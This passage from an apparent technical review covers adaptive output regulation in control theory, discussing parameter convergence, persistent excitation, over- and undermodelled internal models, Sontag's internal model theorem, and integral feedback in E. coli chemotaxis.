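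Short statements of the result tend to leave out the condition on amplitudes. The abstract of the journal version, *Parameter convergence and minimal internal model with an adaptive output regulation problem* (Liu, Chen and Huang, 2009), mentions only minimality, and so does the summary in *Nonadaptive Output Regulation of Second-Order Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*. Zero error with a minimal model doesn't always mean correct parameters, though a reader of either could conclude that it does. The model s⁴ + θ₁s² + θ₂ is minimal for an exosystem with frequencies 1 and 3, but it can still end up anywhere on the line if frequency 3 has zero amplitude.

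Some designs assume excitation from the outset. *Data-Driven Adaptive Output Regulation of Unknown Linear Systems* (Liu, Wang and Yi, 2025) covers the case where neither the plant nor the exosystem is known. An identifier repeatedly corrects the internal model from data, and the theorem guarantees zero error only under persistent excitation. Someone who knew that the signal met this assumption could trust the identified model for that reason, not because the error vanished.

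### Counting spectral lines

A designer cannot easily check persistent excitation in advance if it concerns signals inside the loop. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control* (Boyd and Sastry, 1986) states the condition for the external reference signal instead. The paper studies model reference adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts its parameters until the plant's output matches that of a chosen reference model. The uncertainty here is about the plant rather than the exosystem.

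Their criterion depends on the number of lines in the reference signal's spectrum. A constant contributes one line, at frequency zero, and a sinusoid of frequency ν contributes two, at ν and −ν. The parameter error and the output error converge exponentially to zero if and only if the spectrum has at least as many lines as unknown parameters. A constant plus one sinusoid is enough for three parameters, and a signal with a continuous spectrum is enough for any number.

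With only k lines and N > k parameters, the estimates approach a set of dimension N − k, which contains exactly the parameter values that make the controlled plant match the reference model at the k frequencies present. The proof uses only two facts about the controller: the parameter error becomes perpendicular to the signal, and the updates slow down. Boyd and Sastry describe both properties as nearly universal in adaptive systems, and the design by Liu and colleagues has both.

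A simulation by Boyd and Sastry shows the effect with two parameters. The plant is 2/(s + 1), the reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the control signal is c₀ times the reference plus d₀ times the output. The correct values are c₀ = 1.5 and d₀ = −1. The first two runs use the same constant reference and differ only in the starting values.

| Reference signal | Starting (c₀, d₀) | Final (c₀, d₀) | Controlled plant |
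|---|---|---|---|
| constant, 2 | (0, 0) | (0.85, −0.35) | 1.7/(s + 1.7) |
| constant, 2 | (−0.75, 0.75) | (1.25, −0.75) | 2.5/(s + 2.5) |
| 4 sin 1.5t | not stated | (1.5, −1) | 3/(s + 3) |

With the constant reference, the output error is zero whenever c₀ + d₀ = 0.5, and all three final pairs satisfy this equation. The first controller holds the output at exactly the right level, but it would respond to a change in the reference only a little more than half as fast as the reference model. The sinusoid determines both parameters because it has two spectral lines.

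### Do typical initial states excite everything?

The examples with wrong parameters all depend on a mode with an amplitude of exactly zero, and one can object that this almost never happens. Boyd and Sastry themselves write that the parameters fail to converge only for "very special reference signals". *A geometric characterisation of persistently exciting signals generated by autonomous systems*, by Padoan, Scarciotti and Astolfi, gives a precise condition for an exosystem w' = Sw whose solutions neither grow nor decay. Its state is persistently exciting if and only if the vectors w(0), Sw(0), S²w(0) and so on span the whole state space.

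They work this out for a constant and a sinusoid of frequency Ω, where the state has three components. The determinant of the first three vectors is

−Ω³ w₁(0) (w₂(0)² + w₃(0)²).

It is zero only if the constant or the sinusoid starts at zero. In the three-dimensional space of initial states, these exceptions form a plane and a line, respectively. Neither has any volume, so an initial state drawn at random from any continuous distribution would avoid them with probability one.

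The objection is correct if the exosystem's frequencies are distinct, its initial state is typical, every mode affects the steady-state input and the model is minimal. The theorem by Liu and colleagues then applies, so the estimates converge to their true values and learning recovers the whole exosystem.

But minimality is a demanding assumption, because a designer who doesn't know how many modes there are will usually include spare oscillators. Suppose the exosystem has only frequency 1 and the model is again s⁴ + θ₁s² + θ₂. Every non-zero initial state fully excites the exosystem, but the parameters still have to satisfy only one equation, 1 − θ₁ + θ₂ = 0. No initial state can remove the remaining freedom, which also appears in simulations of overmodelling. Boyd and Sastry include constants and single sinusoids among their special signals, and point out that adaptive controllers in regulator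 applications have constant references. A constant fully excites its one-mode exosystem but supplies only one spectral line, however many parameters the controller has.

A typical initial state also does not help with a mode that cancels before it affects the error. Li and Weiss note that such a mode can be missing from the signal they analyse even when the plant meets the standard condition for regulation. Initial states also need not come from a continuous distribution. For example, if a mode represents a pump's vibration, its amplitude is exactly zero whenever the pump is off.

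Learning is slow when some amplitudes are very small, even if none is zero. Let the steady-state input in the earlier example be cos t + a cos 3t. For any non-zero a, the estimates converge to the true pair, (10, 9). If the updates are slow compared with the oscillations, we can average the learning rule over a period. For small a, the estimates then approach the line 1 − θ₁ + θ₂ = 0 quickly and move along it more slowly, by a factor of about 1/(16a²). This factor is 625 for a = 0.01 and 62,500 for a = 0.001. Estimates that start at (3, 6) would first come close to the false pair (5, 4) and only much later reach (10, 9).

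In the meantime, the regulated error would give little warning. In the previous section's loop, the model with frequencies 1 and 2 would leave an error of only 0.0035 when a = 0.01, which sensor noise could easily hide.

The general theory gives the same picture. Boyd and Sastry point out that the set to which the estimates converge depends only on which frequencies are present, while the speed also depends on their power. For the learning rule above, Jenkins and colleagues prove that over each window of length T the squared parameter error shrinks at least by the factor

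1 − 2α² / (U²T(1 + U²T)²),

where U is an upper bound on the size of the signal. As α tends to zero, the factor tends to 1 and the guarantee disappears. The guarantee is weak even for strong excitation. For cos t + cos 3t, with T = 2π, it promises a reduction of only about four parts in a hundred million per window, although actual convergence can be much faster.

Jenkins and colleagues find that, in model reference adaptive control, even a rich reference signal does not ensure a uniform rate of convergence, because the excitation inside the loop also depends on the controller's initial state. The errors change arbitrarily slowly in some regions, which extend infinitely far from the correct values.

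Borghesi and colleagues show that a persistently exciting signal remains so after any sufficiently small disturbance, but note that the allowable size depends on the signal. For cos t + 0.01 cos 3t, a disturbance of amplitude 0.01 can remove the second frequency, and the signal then loses its persistent excitation.

Li and Weiss's method also needs time to find weak components. Every four blocks of data, its detection threshold halves and the block length grows sixteenfold. A component with half the amplitude can therefore take about sixteen times as long to detect.

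## What if the controller models more or fewer signals than are present?

A designer who doesn't know how many sinusoids will occur must still choose how many oscillators to include in the internal model. Overmodelling means including more oscillators than there are sinusoids in the signal, and undermodelling means including fewer. As the previous section showed, a model whose estimates settle at zero error contains every excited frequency that affects the steady-state input and may contain others, so zero error puts only a lower limit on the model's size.

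### What adaptation aims at

Serrani, Isidori and Marconi (2001), in *Semi-global nonlinear output regulation with adaptive internal model*, proposed a design for nonlinear plants and exosystems with unknown frequencies. A stabiliser and an internal model run in parallel, and adaptation tunes the internal model to reproduce the steady-state input. The internal model need not copy the whole exosystem, because it can omit any mode that is not excited.

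Isidori and colleagues credit that paper with much of the later interest in the problem. In 2012 they stated explicitly what several earlier results had implied, that only estimation needs every frequency to be excited. In *Robust Nonlinear Regulation* (2017), Forte, Marconi and Teel kept the narrower aim and used identifiers that estimate the steady-state control law itself.

Some designs do rely on finding the true frequencies. The controller in *Time-Varying Internal Models and Regulation of Unknown Harmonic Signals* (2020) estimates the frequencies from the reference signal and copies the estimates into its internal model. By the paper's theorem, regulation succeeds if every estimate converges to its true value. The theorem doesn't establish the converse, that zero error implies correct frequencies.

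### Too many, exactly enough and too few oscillators

*Adaptive Regulator for Uncertain Linear Minimum Phase Systems with Unknown Undermodeled Exosystems* (Marino and Tomei, 2008) treats all three cases with a single controller. The plant is linear with partly unknown coefficients, and it is minimum phase, meaning that all its zeros have negative real parts. The controller receives only the tracking error. The table gives the guarantees when m sinusoids are excited and affect the steady-state input.

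| Oscillators in the model | Regulated error | Parameter estimates |
|---|---|---|
| more than m | tends to zero | stay bounded |
| exactly m | tends to zero exponentially | converge exponentially to the true values |
| fewer than m | falls exponentially to within a residual bound | stay bounded |

The differences come from two terms in the error equation. In simplified form it is

e' = −ke + µᵀ(θ − θ̂) − r,

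where θ contains the model's correct parameters, θ̂ the estimates and µ the signals that the parameters multiply. The last term, r, is the sum of the sinusoids for which the model has no oscillator.

When the controller has exactly enough oscillators, r is zero and the signals in µ that come from the steady-state input are persistently exciting. Adding a term to the Lyapunov function can then make the parameter error appear in the function's derivative. The resulting function W satisfies W' ≤ −aW for some positive a, so the regulated error and the parameter error both decay exponentially.

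If the controller has too few oscillators, the signal has more than enough sinusoids to excite the parameters, but r is no longer zero. The inequality becomes W' ≤ −aW + br², so W is guaranteed to fall only while aW exceeds br². The resulting bound on the error is proportional to the number of missing sinusoids times the sum of their amplitudes.

If the controller has too many oscillators, r is again zero, but the signal has too few sinusoids to be persistently exciting. The proof therefore cannot use the extra term and relies on Barbalat's lemma, which shows that the error converges to zero but not how fast.

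One might hope to recognise an exact match by the speed of convergence. But the theorem only fails to guarantee exponential convergence for an overmodelled signal; it doesn't show that convergence is slow. In the earlier example with the model s⁴ + θ₁s² + θ₂ and the signal cos t, the learning rule gives

p' = −2p cos² t

for the prediction error p. This error decays exponentially even though the model has a spare oscillator.

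Marino and Tomei simulate an unstable plant with two state variables and a model with two oscillators. The number of sinusoids changes twice during the run.

| Time | Disturbance on the plant | Sinusoid in the reference | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 s | sin ω₁t + 0.2 sin ω₃t | frequency ω₂ | one oscillator too few |
| 50 to 100 s | sin ω₁t | frequency ω₂ | exactly enough |
| after 100 s | sin ω₁t | none | one oscillator too many |

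The theorem guarantees that the error converges to zero under the conditions of both the second and third intervals, but it guarantees correct estimates only for the second. After 100 s, only one sinusoid remains, which gives one equation for two parameters. Estimates that were accurate in the second interval may not stay accurate, because removing the reference disturbs the loop and the resulting error changes the estimates. An observer who saw only the error could not tell whether the estimates had returned to the correct values.

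### A controller that estimates no frequencies

The design by Isidori and colleagues uses a fixed nonlinear equation as its internal model. Every sum of up to m sinusoids satisfies this equation, whatever their frequencies, so the model has no adjustable frequencies.

The case of one sinusoid shows how this is possible. If u is a sinusoid of frequency ω, then

u'' = −c₀u − c₁u',  with c₀ = ω² and c₁ = 0.

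Differentiating once gives u''' = −c₀u' − c₁u''. These two equations determine c₀ and c₁ from u and its first three derivatives. Differentiating again and inserting the solution gives

u'''' = (u''³ − 2u'u''u''' + u(u''')²) / (uu'' − (u')²).

The equation no longer contains the frequency. For a sinusoid of amplitude a, the denominator is −a²ω², which is zero only when the sinusoid is absent. The equation has four state variables, u and its first three derivatives, and their starting values determine the solution's amplitude, phase, frequency and rate of growth or decay. This model stores the frequency of a sinusoid in its state, just as an integrator stores the size of a constant.

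For m sinusoids, the same elimination involves 2m unknown coefficients and gives a model with 4m state variables. The controller runs this model as a high-gain observer, using strong corrections based on the error to push the model's state towards the steady-state input and its derivatives.

If fewer than m sinusoids are present, the equations no longer determine the coefficients uniquely, and the denominator for m sinusoids becomes zero. The controller therefore computes a determinant for each number of sinusoids from 1 to m and uses the formula for the largest number whose determinant is not close to zero.

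Leaving the coefficients undetermined does no harm, as the model s⁴ + θ₁s² + θ₂ illustrates. It predicts

u'''' = −θ₁u'' − θ₂u,

which for u = cos t equals (θ₁ − θ₂)u. Every pair on the line 1 − θ₁ + θ₂ = 0 therefore gives the same prediction, u'''' = u. Isidori and colleagues prove this in general: all coefficients that fit the signal give the same value for the highest derivative, which is the only thing the controller needs from them.

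This is why convergence stays exponential even when the controller has spare oscillators. In the design by Marino and Tomei, the parameter estimates are separate state variables, and only an exciting signal can force their errors to decay. The design here has no such variables, so its observer has to recover only the signal and its derivatives, which are unique even when the coefficients are not. The observer converges exponentially because of its high gain.

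The result also requires that the plant's internal motion settle exponentially, as it does in linear minimum-phase plants, and that the designer know a positive lower bound on the amplitudes of the sinusoids present. With that bound, the controller can distinguish a small nonzero determinant from zero.

If the model has too few oscillators, the final error is at most

c · max|ν| / g^(4m+1),

where g is the observer's gain, c is a constant and ν is the amount by which the fixed equation misses the highest derivative. A designer can make this error as small as desired by raising g, without adding any of the missing frequencies to the model.

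### Five phases of one simulation

Isidori and colleagues test their controller on a modified Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear plant with two state variables. The plant contains cubic terms, so following a reference of frequency ω requires a steady-state input with frequencies ω and 3ω. The controller's internal model allows for two sinusoids, which takes eight state variables. The gain is g = 10, and the controller's equations stay the same throughout the run.

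| Time | Reference | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 s | two sinusoids, frequencies 1 and 3 | too small | about 10⁻⁴ |
| 25 to 50 s | one sinusoid, frequency 1 | exactly large enough | tends to zero |
| 50 to 60 s | frequency falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 | exactly large enough, but the frequency is changing | stays bounded |
| 60 to 90 s | one sinusoid, frequency 0.5 | exactly large enough | tends to zero |
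| 90 to 110 s | zero | two oscillators too many | tends to zero |

In the first phase, the cubic terms combine the two reference frequencies, so the steady-state input contains eight sinusoids by the paper's count. With reference frequencies 1 and 3, some of these coincide, leaving at most five distinct frequencies (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9). A model for two sinusoids cannot generate all of them, but the error is only about 10⁻⁴ because the gain is high.

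In the second phase, the model's state comes to encode frequencies 1 and 3, and in the fourth phase 0.5 and 1.5. In the last phase, the steady-state input is zero, so the state also tends to zero and no longer encodes any frequency. Regulation is perfect in the limit, but this shows only that the controller can produce no signal when none is needed. The fixed equation still lets the controller adapt to new sinusoids, as it did earlier in the run, but zero error with no reference is not evidence of that ability.

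The internal state can provide information that the error does not. Isidori and colleagues show that if the designer knows an upper limit on the number of sinusoids in the steady-state input, the determinants reveal the actual number after a long enough wait. They suggest using this count to remove unnecessary oscillators, because a large model with high gain is difficult to implement.

### Counting the sinusoids

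In *Global exponential regulation of discrete time linear systems*, Marino and Santosuosso (2011) design a controller that counts the sinusoids present. The plant is linear, discrete-time and fully known. The designer needs an upper limit M on the number of sinusoids with unknown frequencies, but need not know how many are present.

The detector computes a signal from the measured error and the control input, then passes it through a filter with 2M + 2 state variables. It adds up the products of these variables in a square matrix, giving older data less weight. The determinant of the block formed by the matrix's first 2i rows and columns stays above some positive value if at least i sinusoids are present, and decays to zero otherwise.

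The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the previous section's example of persistent excitation, where the matrix of integrals has determinant zero for the input cos t and 64π² for cos t + cos 3t.

A fixed threshold could miss a weak sinusoid, so the detector compares each determinant with another quantity, which shrinks to zero if the determinant stays positive and settles at a positive value if the determinant decays. Marino and Santosuosso prove that the count of sinusoids is correct after a finite number of steps and stays correct.

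The controller then estimates only as many parameters as the number of excited sinusoids requires, so those sinusoids are enough for persistent excitation. The estimates and the regulated error converge exponentially whichever modes the exosystem's initial state excites, even if it excites none.

In the simulation, M = 2 and the plant is unstable. The input needed for regulation includes a constant and a changing number of sinusoids. A separate part of the controller handles the constant.

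| Steps | Sinusoidal part | Parameters to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 400 | sin 1.3k | 1 |
| 401 to 1200 | sin 1.3k − sin 0.5k | 2 |
| 1201 to 1400 | none | 0 |

The detector recognises all three situations, even with noise added to the disturbance. When the count falls to zero, the algorithm sets every frequency parameter to zero. In the last stage, the parameters therefore no longer encode the frequencies 1.3 and 0.5, which the controller had identified earlier. In an ordinary adaptive controller, the parameters of an absent sinusoid can take any value, whereas this controller deletes them. Neither approach affects the error while the sinusoid is absent.

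*Regulation of Linear Systems with Unknown Additive Sinusoidal Sensor Disturbances* (Marino, Santosuosso and Tomei, 2008) gives a continuous-time version. Its detector produces a list of indicators, and the i-th indicator tends to 1 if at least i sinusoids are present and to 0 otherwise. A decay term removes the surplus parameter estimates.

In that problem, some sinusoids affect the plant or the reference, while others only corrupt the sensor's readings. The controller has to respond to the first group and ignore the second, but a correct list of frequencies does not show which group each sinusoid belongs to. Marino and colleagues assume that the designer knows which frequency bands contain the sensor's disturbances, and that the other sinusoids lie outside those bands.

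### Unknown plants and noisy measurements

Liu, Wang and Yi's data-driven regulator, published in December 2025, first finds a stabilising feedback from recorded inputs and outputs of the unknown plant. It then runs with a provisional internal model until the loop has settled, updates the model's parameters and repeats the process.

The loop's settled signals can be used to correct a wrong internal model. Li and Weiss note, in describing an earlier design with the same kind of identifier, that the signals between updates keep the exosystem's frequencies even when the parameters are incorrect. The error drives the internal model at these frequencies. A least-squares fit then estimates the coefficients that would let the internal model produce the same motion without an error driving it. These are the exosystem's coefficients, provided that the data determine them uniquely.

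This condition is the theorem's requirement of persistent excitation, which applies to the internal model's state. Without persistent excitation, the theorem guarantees only that the loop's signals stay bounded. The wait between updates must also be long enough, the designer must know the number of state variables in the plant and in the exosystem, and the recorded data must be rich enough to represent the plant's behaviour.

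A surplus mode violates the excitation condition. Suppose the exosystem has two frequencies, so the internal model has four state variables, but only one frequency is excited. Once the loop has settled, the model's state moves in a plane, and this motion isn't enough to determine four parameters. The published simulation avoids this problem because its exosystem has one frequency, 2, and its model has exactly two parameters. They start at (1, −1) and end at (−4, 0), the coefficients of η and η' in η'' = −4η, which is the equation of a sinusoid of frequency 2.

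Li and Weiss (November 2026) try to recover only the active modes, so they do not assume that every mode is excited. They require a known linear plant that satisfies the standard conditions for regulation, and constant frequencies within a known band. The designer does not need to know the number of frequencies, their spacing, a lower limit on their amplitudes or the strength of the noise.

Under these conditions, with probability one, the estimated number of positive frequencies is correct from some block of data onwards. The errors in the estimated frequencies shrink faster than the inverse of the block length. These results apply in the limit as the blocks grow longer. Li and Weiss suggest limiting the block length in practice so that the controller can respond sooner to a change in frequency, but it then resolves the frequencies less accurately.

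Noise prevents the tracking error from vanishing even after the controller has found the right frequencies. Its mean tends to zero, but its mean square tends to the value that a controller with the correct frequencies from the start would also have. In the paper's example, an unstable plant has to follow

1 + cos 0.8t + 0.6 cos 3.2t,

and the limiting mean-square error is about 7.38δ², where δ measures the strength of the sensor noise. For the largest noise level in the simulations, δ = 0.2, this gives a typical error of about 0.54. The frequency estimates nevertheless converge to the true values, so a substantial error can accompany an accurate model.

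The estimator in this design identifies frequencies equally well whether or not regulation succeeds, because the control doesn't affect the residual signal. The controller limits its gain so that inaccurate early frequency estimates can't cause an excessive response. The tracking theorem requires this limit to exceed the ideal gain, but the identification theorem doesn't. In the example, the ideal gain is about 339 and the limit is 500. If the limit were too low, the controller would still identify the right frequencies, but the tracking theorem would no longer guarantee regulation.

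## What is the certified model a model of?

The internal model of a successful regulator generates the steady-state input, which depends on both the plant and the exosystem. A correct internal model can therefore have fewer or more modes than the exosystem.

For a nonlinear plant x' = f(x, u, w) with error e = h(x, w), two functions of the exosystem's state describe perfect regulation. The plant moves along x = π(w), and the control signal u = c(w) keeps it there. The functions satisfy the regulator equations

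(∂π/∂w)Sw = f(π(w), c(w), w),  0 = h(π(w), w).

The first equation makes the motion obey the plant's dynamics, and the second keeps the error at zero. *Data-driven design of steady-state feedforward inputs for nonlinear systems under partial measurement* (Govind Raju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the controller has to be able to produce c(w). It does not need to reproduce w.

### Modes that drop out

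Suppose two pumps run at the same speed and shake a linear plant. An exosystem with one oscillator per pump has four state variables. But two sinusoids of the same frequency add up to a single sinusoid at that frequency, so a controller with one oscillator can cancel them. This remains true if the plant's coefficients change, because a linear plant changes only a sinusoid's amplitude and phase. We can therefore infer the pumps' speed from perfect regulation, but not how many pumps there are.

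An exosystem is observable if its output over time determines its state. The exosystem with two pumps is not observable, since many combinations of the two vibrations have the same sum. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003), Sontag proves that a linear internal model contains an exact copy of the exosystem's matrix if the exosystem is observable. Sontag adds that observability can be assumed without loss of generality, because every linear exosystem has an observable equivalent that generates the same signals. However, the equivalent can have fewer parts than the real environment.

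A mode can also cancel. Let the plant be

x' = −x + u + d,  e = x − r,

with reference r = w₁ and disturbance d = w₁ + w₂, where w₁' = w₂ and w₂' = −w₁. Perfect regulation requires x = r, so the steady-state input is

u* = r' + r − d = w₂ + w₁ − (w₁ + w₂) = 0.

The disturbance pushes the plant along the reference. A proportional controller, u = −e, gives e' = −2e, so the output follows a sinusoid perfectly although the controller contains no oscillator. But if the plant's coefficient changes even slightly, from −1 to −1.1, the steady-state input needed for perfect tracking becomes 0.1r, and the controller needs an oscillator to produce it.

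### Frequencies that the plant adds

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the internal model must be larger than the exosystem. The output y has to follow v₁, where

v₁' = σv₂,  v₂' = −σv₁,

so the exosystem has a single frequency, σ. Leaving out a state that is zero during perfect regulation, the plant is

z' = −z + y,
y' = z − a₁y − a₃y³ + bξ,
ξ' = −ξ + u.

The control signal u reaches y through the lag ξ, which does not change its frequencies in the steady state. We can therefore look at the value of ξ that regulation requires. Setting y = v₁ and, for simplicity, b = 1 gives

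ξ* = (a₁ − 1/(1 + σ²))v₁ + (σ + σ/(1 + σ²))v₂ + a₃v₁³.

The first two terms have frequency σ. With v₁ = A sin(σt + φ), the identity sin³x = (3 sin x − sin 3x)/4 implies that the third term, which is cubic, contains a sinusoid of frequency 3σ with amplitude |a₃|A³/4.

With one quadratic factor for each frequency, the smallest linear model that generates ξ* has the polynomial

(λ² + σ²)(λ² + 9σ²) = λ⁴ + 10σ²λ² + 9σ⁴,

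so it needs four state variables, whereas the exosystem has two. An exact copy of the exosystem would lack the oscillator at 3σ.

In the simulation, σ = 0.2, a₁ = a₃ = b = 1 and the reference is cos 0.2t. The formula above then gives

ξ* ≈ 0.79 cos 0.2t − 0.39 sin 0.2t + 0.25 cos 0.6t.

The tuned model contains both frequencies, so it is correct, as the convergence theorem guarantees. But its frequencies include 0.6, which the exosystem cannot generate, so they can't be read as a list of the exosystem's modes.

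The linear model can also generate signals that this plant never requires. It can combine the frequencies σ and 3σ with any amplitudes and phases, whereas in ξ* the reference determines the amplitude and phase of the 3σ component. A nonlinear generator built from the exosystem's equations and the formula for ξ* would need only two state variables, but it would have to contain the plant's coefficients, which the linear model does not need.

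Designers often don't know which harmonics the plant will create. *Data-driven harmonic output regulation of a class of nonlinear systems* (2024) leaves the number of harmonics in the internal model to the designer, as Astolfi and colleagues do. Govind Raju and colleagues warn that if a model of the plant omits a nonlinear term, the steady-state input calculated from it may lack the corresponding harmonics.

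The required signal can even gain and lose frequencies in the same system. Marino and Tomei, in *Adaptive Nonlinear Regulation for Uncertain Minimum Phase Systems with Unknown Exosystem*, simulate the plant

x₁' = x₂ + w₁x₁² + u,  x₂' = u,  e = x₁ + w₂.

The output has to track −w₂, and the disturbance w₁ multiplies the square of the output. The last column of the table follows from the formula for the steady-state input.

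| Time | w₁ | w₂ | Exosystem's excited frequencies | Frequencies in the steady-state input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 s | sin 2t + 0.2 sin 4t | sin t | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 6 |
| 50 to 100 s | sin 2t | sin t | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| after 100 s | sin 2t | 0 | 2 | none |

In the second interval, the product w₁w₂² equals ½ sin 2t − ¼ sin 4t, which adds frequency 4. After 100 s, the output has to be zero, so the disturbance is multiplied by zero. The disturbance continues at full amplitude, but the control signal needed to reject it tends to zero. A controller could therefore regulate perfectly from then on without any model of frequency 2.

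With a nonlinear plant, the signal the internal model must generate can also depend on the rest of the controller. *Output Regulation by Postprocessing Internal Models* (2021) considers designs in which the error drives the internal model directly. For a linear plant, the settled loop contains only the exosystem's modes, whatever stabilising gains the designer chooses, so the designer can design the internal model first. For a nonlinear plant with a varying exosystem, the paper describes a chicken-and-egg problem, because the internal model has to fit a steady state that depends partly on the stabiliser.

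### Two environments with the same control signal

The example with σ and 3σ leads to a pair of environments that regulation cannot tell apart. Call the simulated system, with its cubic plant and single-frequency exosystem, the first environment. In the second, the plant is linear (a₃ = 0) and the reference is again cos 0.2t, but an external disturbance

d = −0.75 cos 0.2t − 0.25 cos 0.6t

adds to y'. This exosystem really does contain the frequency 0.6.

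During perfect regulation, y = cos 0.2t in both environments. The cubic term in the first environment is then −cos³ 0.2t, which always equals d. Both environments therefore require the same control signal, and a controller that regulates both has the same steady state in each. The design by Liu and colleagues can handle either plant. Its correct model contains the frequencies 0.2 and 0.6 in both cases and does not show whether 0.6 comes from outside the plant or from the plant itself.

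Doubling the reference while leaving any external disturbance unchanged would distinguish the two environments. The component of ξ* at frequency 0.6 would grow from 0.25 to 2 in the first but stay at 0.25 in the second. This difference would appear in the control signal, but the error would still tend to zero in both environments because the model contains both frequencies.

Baltieri and colleagues reach a related conclusion in an abstract setting of sets and functions. In their basic version of the internal model principle, the settled controller models the whole settled system, which consists of the environment, the plant and the controller itself. To get a model of the environment alone, they must also assume that each environmental state occurs together with exactly one state of the plant and controller, an assumption they find hard to motivate.

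### Adaptation to a class of inputs

The theorems for regulators usually assume a known division into plant and controller, which a biologist studying a cell may not have. Sontag instead considers an undivided system with one external input d and one output y,

x' = f(x) + d·g(x),  y = h(x).

The system adapts to a class of inputs if, for every input in the class and every initial state, the state stays bounded and y tends to zero. An exosystem generates these inputs, and its trajectories must keep returning close to where they started, as constants and sinusoids do.

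The theorem doesn't assume robustness. It requires signal detection instead, meaning that the output must reflect sudden changes in the input. More precisely, there must be a number r such that the first r − 1 derivatives of y don't depend on the current input, while the r-th has the form

y⁽ʳ⁾ = b(x) + a(x)d,

where a(x) is never zero. This excludes systems whose output never moves, a job that the robustness premise does in the original theorem.

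With two technical conditions, which all linear systems meet, Sontag proves that a change of coordinates splits the state into two parts, z₁ and z₂. The first consists of y and its derivatives up to order r − 1. The second obeys

z₂' = f₂(y, z₂),

so it receives no information from outside except the output. When y = 0, this second part can generate every input in the class.

The key step is short. Sontag first shows that for each input in the class, the system has a trajectory on which y is zero at all times. All derivatives of y are then zero too, so z₁ = 0 and

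0 = b(0, z₂) + a(0, z₂)d.

Because a is not zero, we can solve for the input: d = −b(0, z₂)/a(0, z₂). The right-hand side depends only on z₂, which evolves on its own, so the input must be a function of the internal state.

A small linear system shows how little machinery this requires:

x₁' = −x₁ + d,  x₂' = x₁ − x₂,  y = x₁ − x₂.

For a constant input, both states settle at d and the output returns to zero. The system subtracts a delayed copy of a signal from the signal itself, with no feedback from x₂ to x₁. But x₂' = y, so x₂ integrates the output, and in the coordinates y and x₂ the first equation becomes y' = −2y − x₂ + d, which looks like integral feedback. When y = 0, x₂ equals the input, as the theorem requires.

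This adaptation depends on an exact match. If the output were x₁ − 0.9x₂, a constant input would leave a permanent output of 0.1d. Sontag's theorem still implies that the matched system contains an internal model, because it requires only that the system adapt, not that it keep adapting after its components change.

### The integrator in a bacterium

*E. coli* steers towards attractants using receptors that control the kinase CheA, an enzyme whose activity affects the motors that drive the cell's flagella. This activity adapts, so added attractant lowers it only temporarily.

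Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explain the adaptation by integral feedback. They build on evidence that adaptation remains precise after large changes in the amounts and reaction rates of the proteins involved. A system that relied on an exact match, like the one above, would lose its precision after such changes. Yi and colleagues show that an existing model of the network contains an integrator, and argue that robust perfect adaptation requires integral control in some form.

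Sontag shows where the integrator is in one model of the receptors. Let x₁ and x₂ be the concentrations of free and attractant-bound receptors in the chemical form that can be active, and let d be the concentration of attractant. The equations are

x₁' = a₁ − a₂x₁ + a₃x₂ − a₄x₁d,
x₂' = a₅ − a₆x₂ + a₄x₁d.

Binding moves receptors from the first group to the second without changing their total. Adding the equations therefore removes d:

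(x₁ + x₂)' = a₁ + a₅ − a₂x₁ − (a₆ − a₃)x₂.

In this model, the total x₁ + x₂ changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the resting and current activity. It therefore integrates the error and can stop changing only when the activity is back at its resting level. The signal-detection condition fails only if free and bound receptors are equally active, and then attractant would have no effect on the output.

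Real cells may adapt only approximately. In *An approximate internal model principle* (2008), Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias let the enzyme that inactivates receptors act at slightly different rates on free and bound receptors. The activity then returns to within order ε of its resting level, where ε is the difference in rates, and the integrator also becomes approximate. They prove more generally that approximate adaptation with signal detection implies an approximate internal model. The theorem doesn't apply to the earlier high-gain controller, which left a small error without an oscillator, because it covers systems that depend smoothly on ε down to ε = 0, and that controller's error would vanish only at infinite gain.

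### Steadily changing concentrations

If the cell's internal model is a single integrator, the cell should adapt to constant concentrations but not to steadily changing ones. Shimizu, Tu and Berg (2010), in *A modular gradient-sensing network for chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, tested cells with both kinds of stimulus. They used a fluorescence method that measures kinase activity in hundreds of cells at once, and exposed the cells to the attractant α-methyl-aspartate at the concentration

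L(t) = L₀·exp(rt).

They chose exponential ramps because the receptors respond to the logarithm of the concentration, which changes at the constant rate r.

After a transient, the activity settled at a new constant value, below its resting level when the concentration was rising and above it when the concentration was falling. At 22 °C, the resting activity was about one third of the maximum. For slow ramps, the shift was about −30r, with r in units per second, so a concentration that doubled about every 12 minutes (r = 0.001) lowered the activity by about 0.03.

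The model that Tu, Shimizu and Berg (2008), in *Modeling the chemotactic response of Escherichia coli to time-varying stimuli*, had developed explains the persistent response. Enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors and remove them, and the methylation level m is the integrator's memory. The kinase activity a depends on L and m, and

m' = F(a),

where F is zero only at the resting activity. To keep the activity constant while log L rises steadily, m must also rise steadily. F(a) must then be a non-zero constant, so the activity has to stay away from its resting level. For the same reason, the integrator in Żak's example trails a ramp by a constant amount. Removing the shift would take a second integrator.

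An earlier experiment by Block and colleagues suggested that cells ignore ramps slower than about 0.005 per second upwards or 0.01 downwards. If so, cells would appear to regulate perfectly against slow ramps as well as constants. Shimizu and colleagues found no such threshold down to 0.001 per second in either direction. They think the most plausible explanation for the difference is that the earlier study had only 26 measurements from three cells.

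They also made the logarithm of the concentration oscillate. The activity oscillated at the same frequency, with amplitudes and delays that matched the integrator model without further fitting. The cells showed no sign of an internal oscillator that could cancel these stimuli.

The bacterium benefits from failing to adapt to ramps. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* (Jiang, Ouyang and Tu, 2010) reports simulations in which cells in an exponential gradient drift towards the attractant at a constant speed. A cell that also modelled ramps would cancel the persistent signal that it is moving up the gradient. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) likewise stresses that integral feedback guarantees a return to the resting activity only when the input is constant, and that a cell's movement as it navigates can keep its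 sensors away from the resting level.

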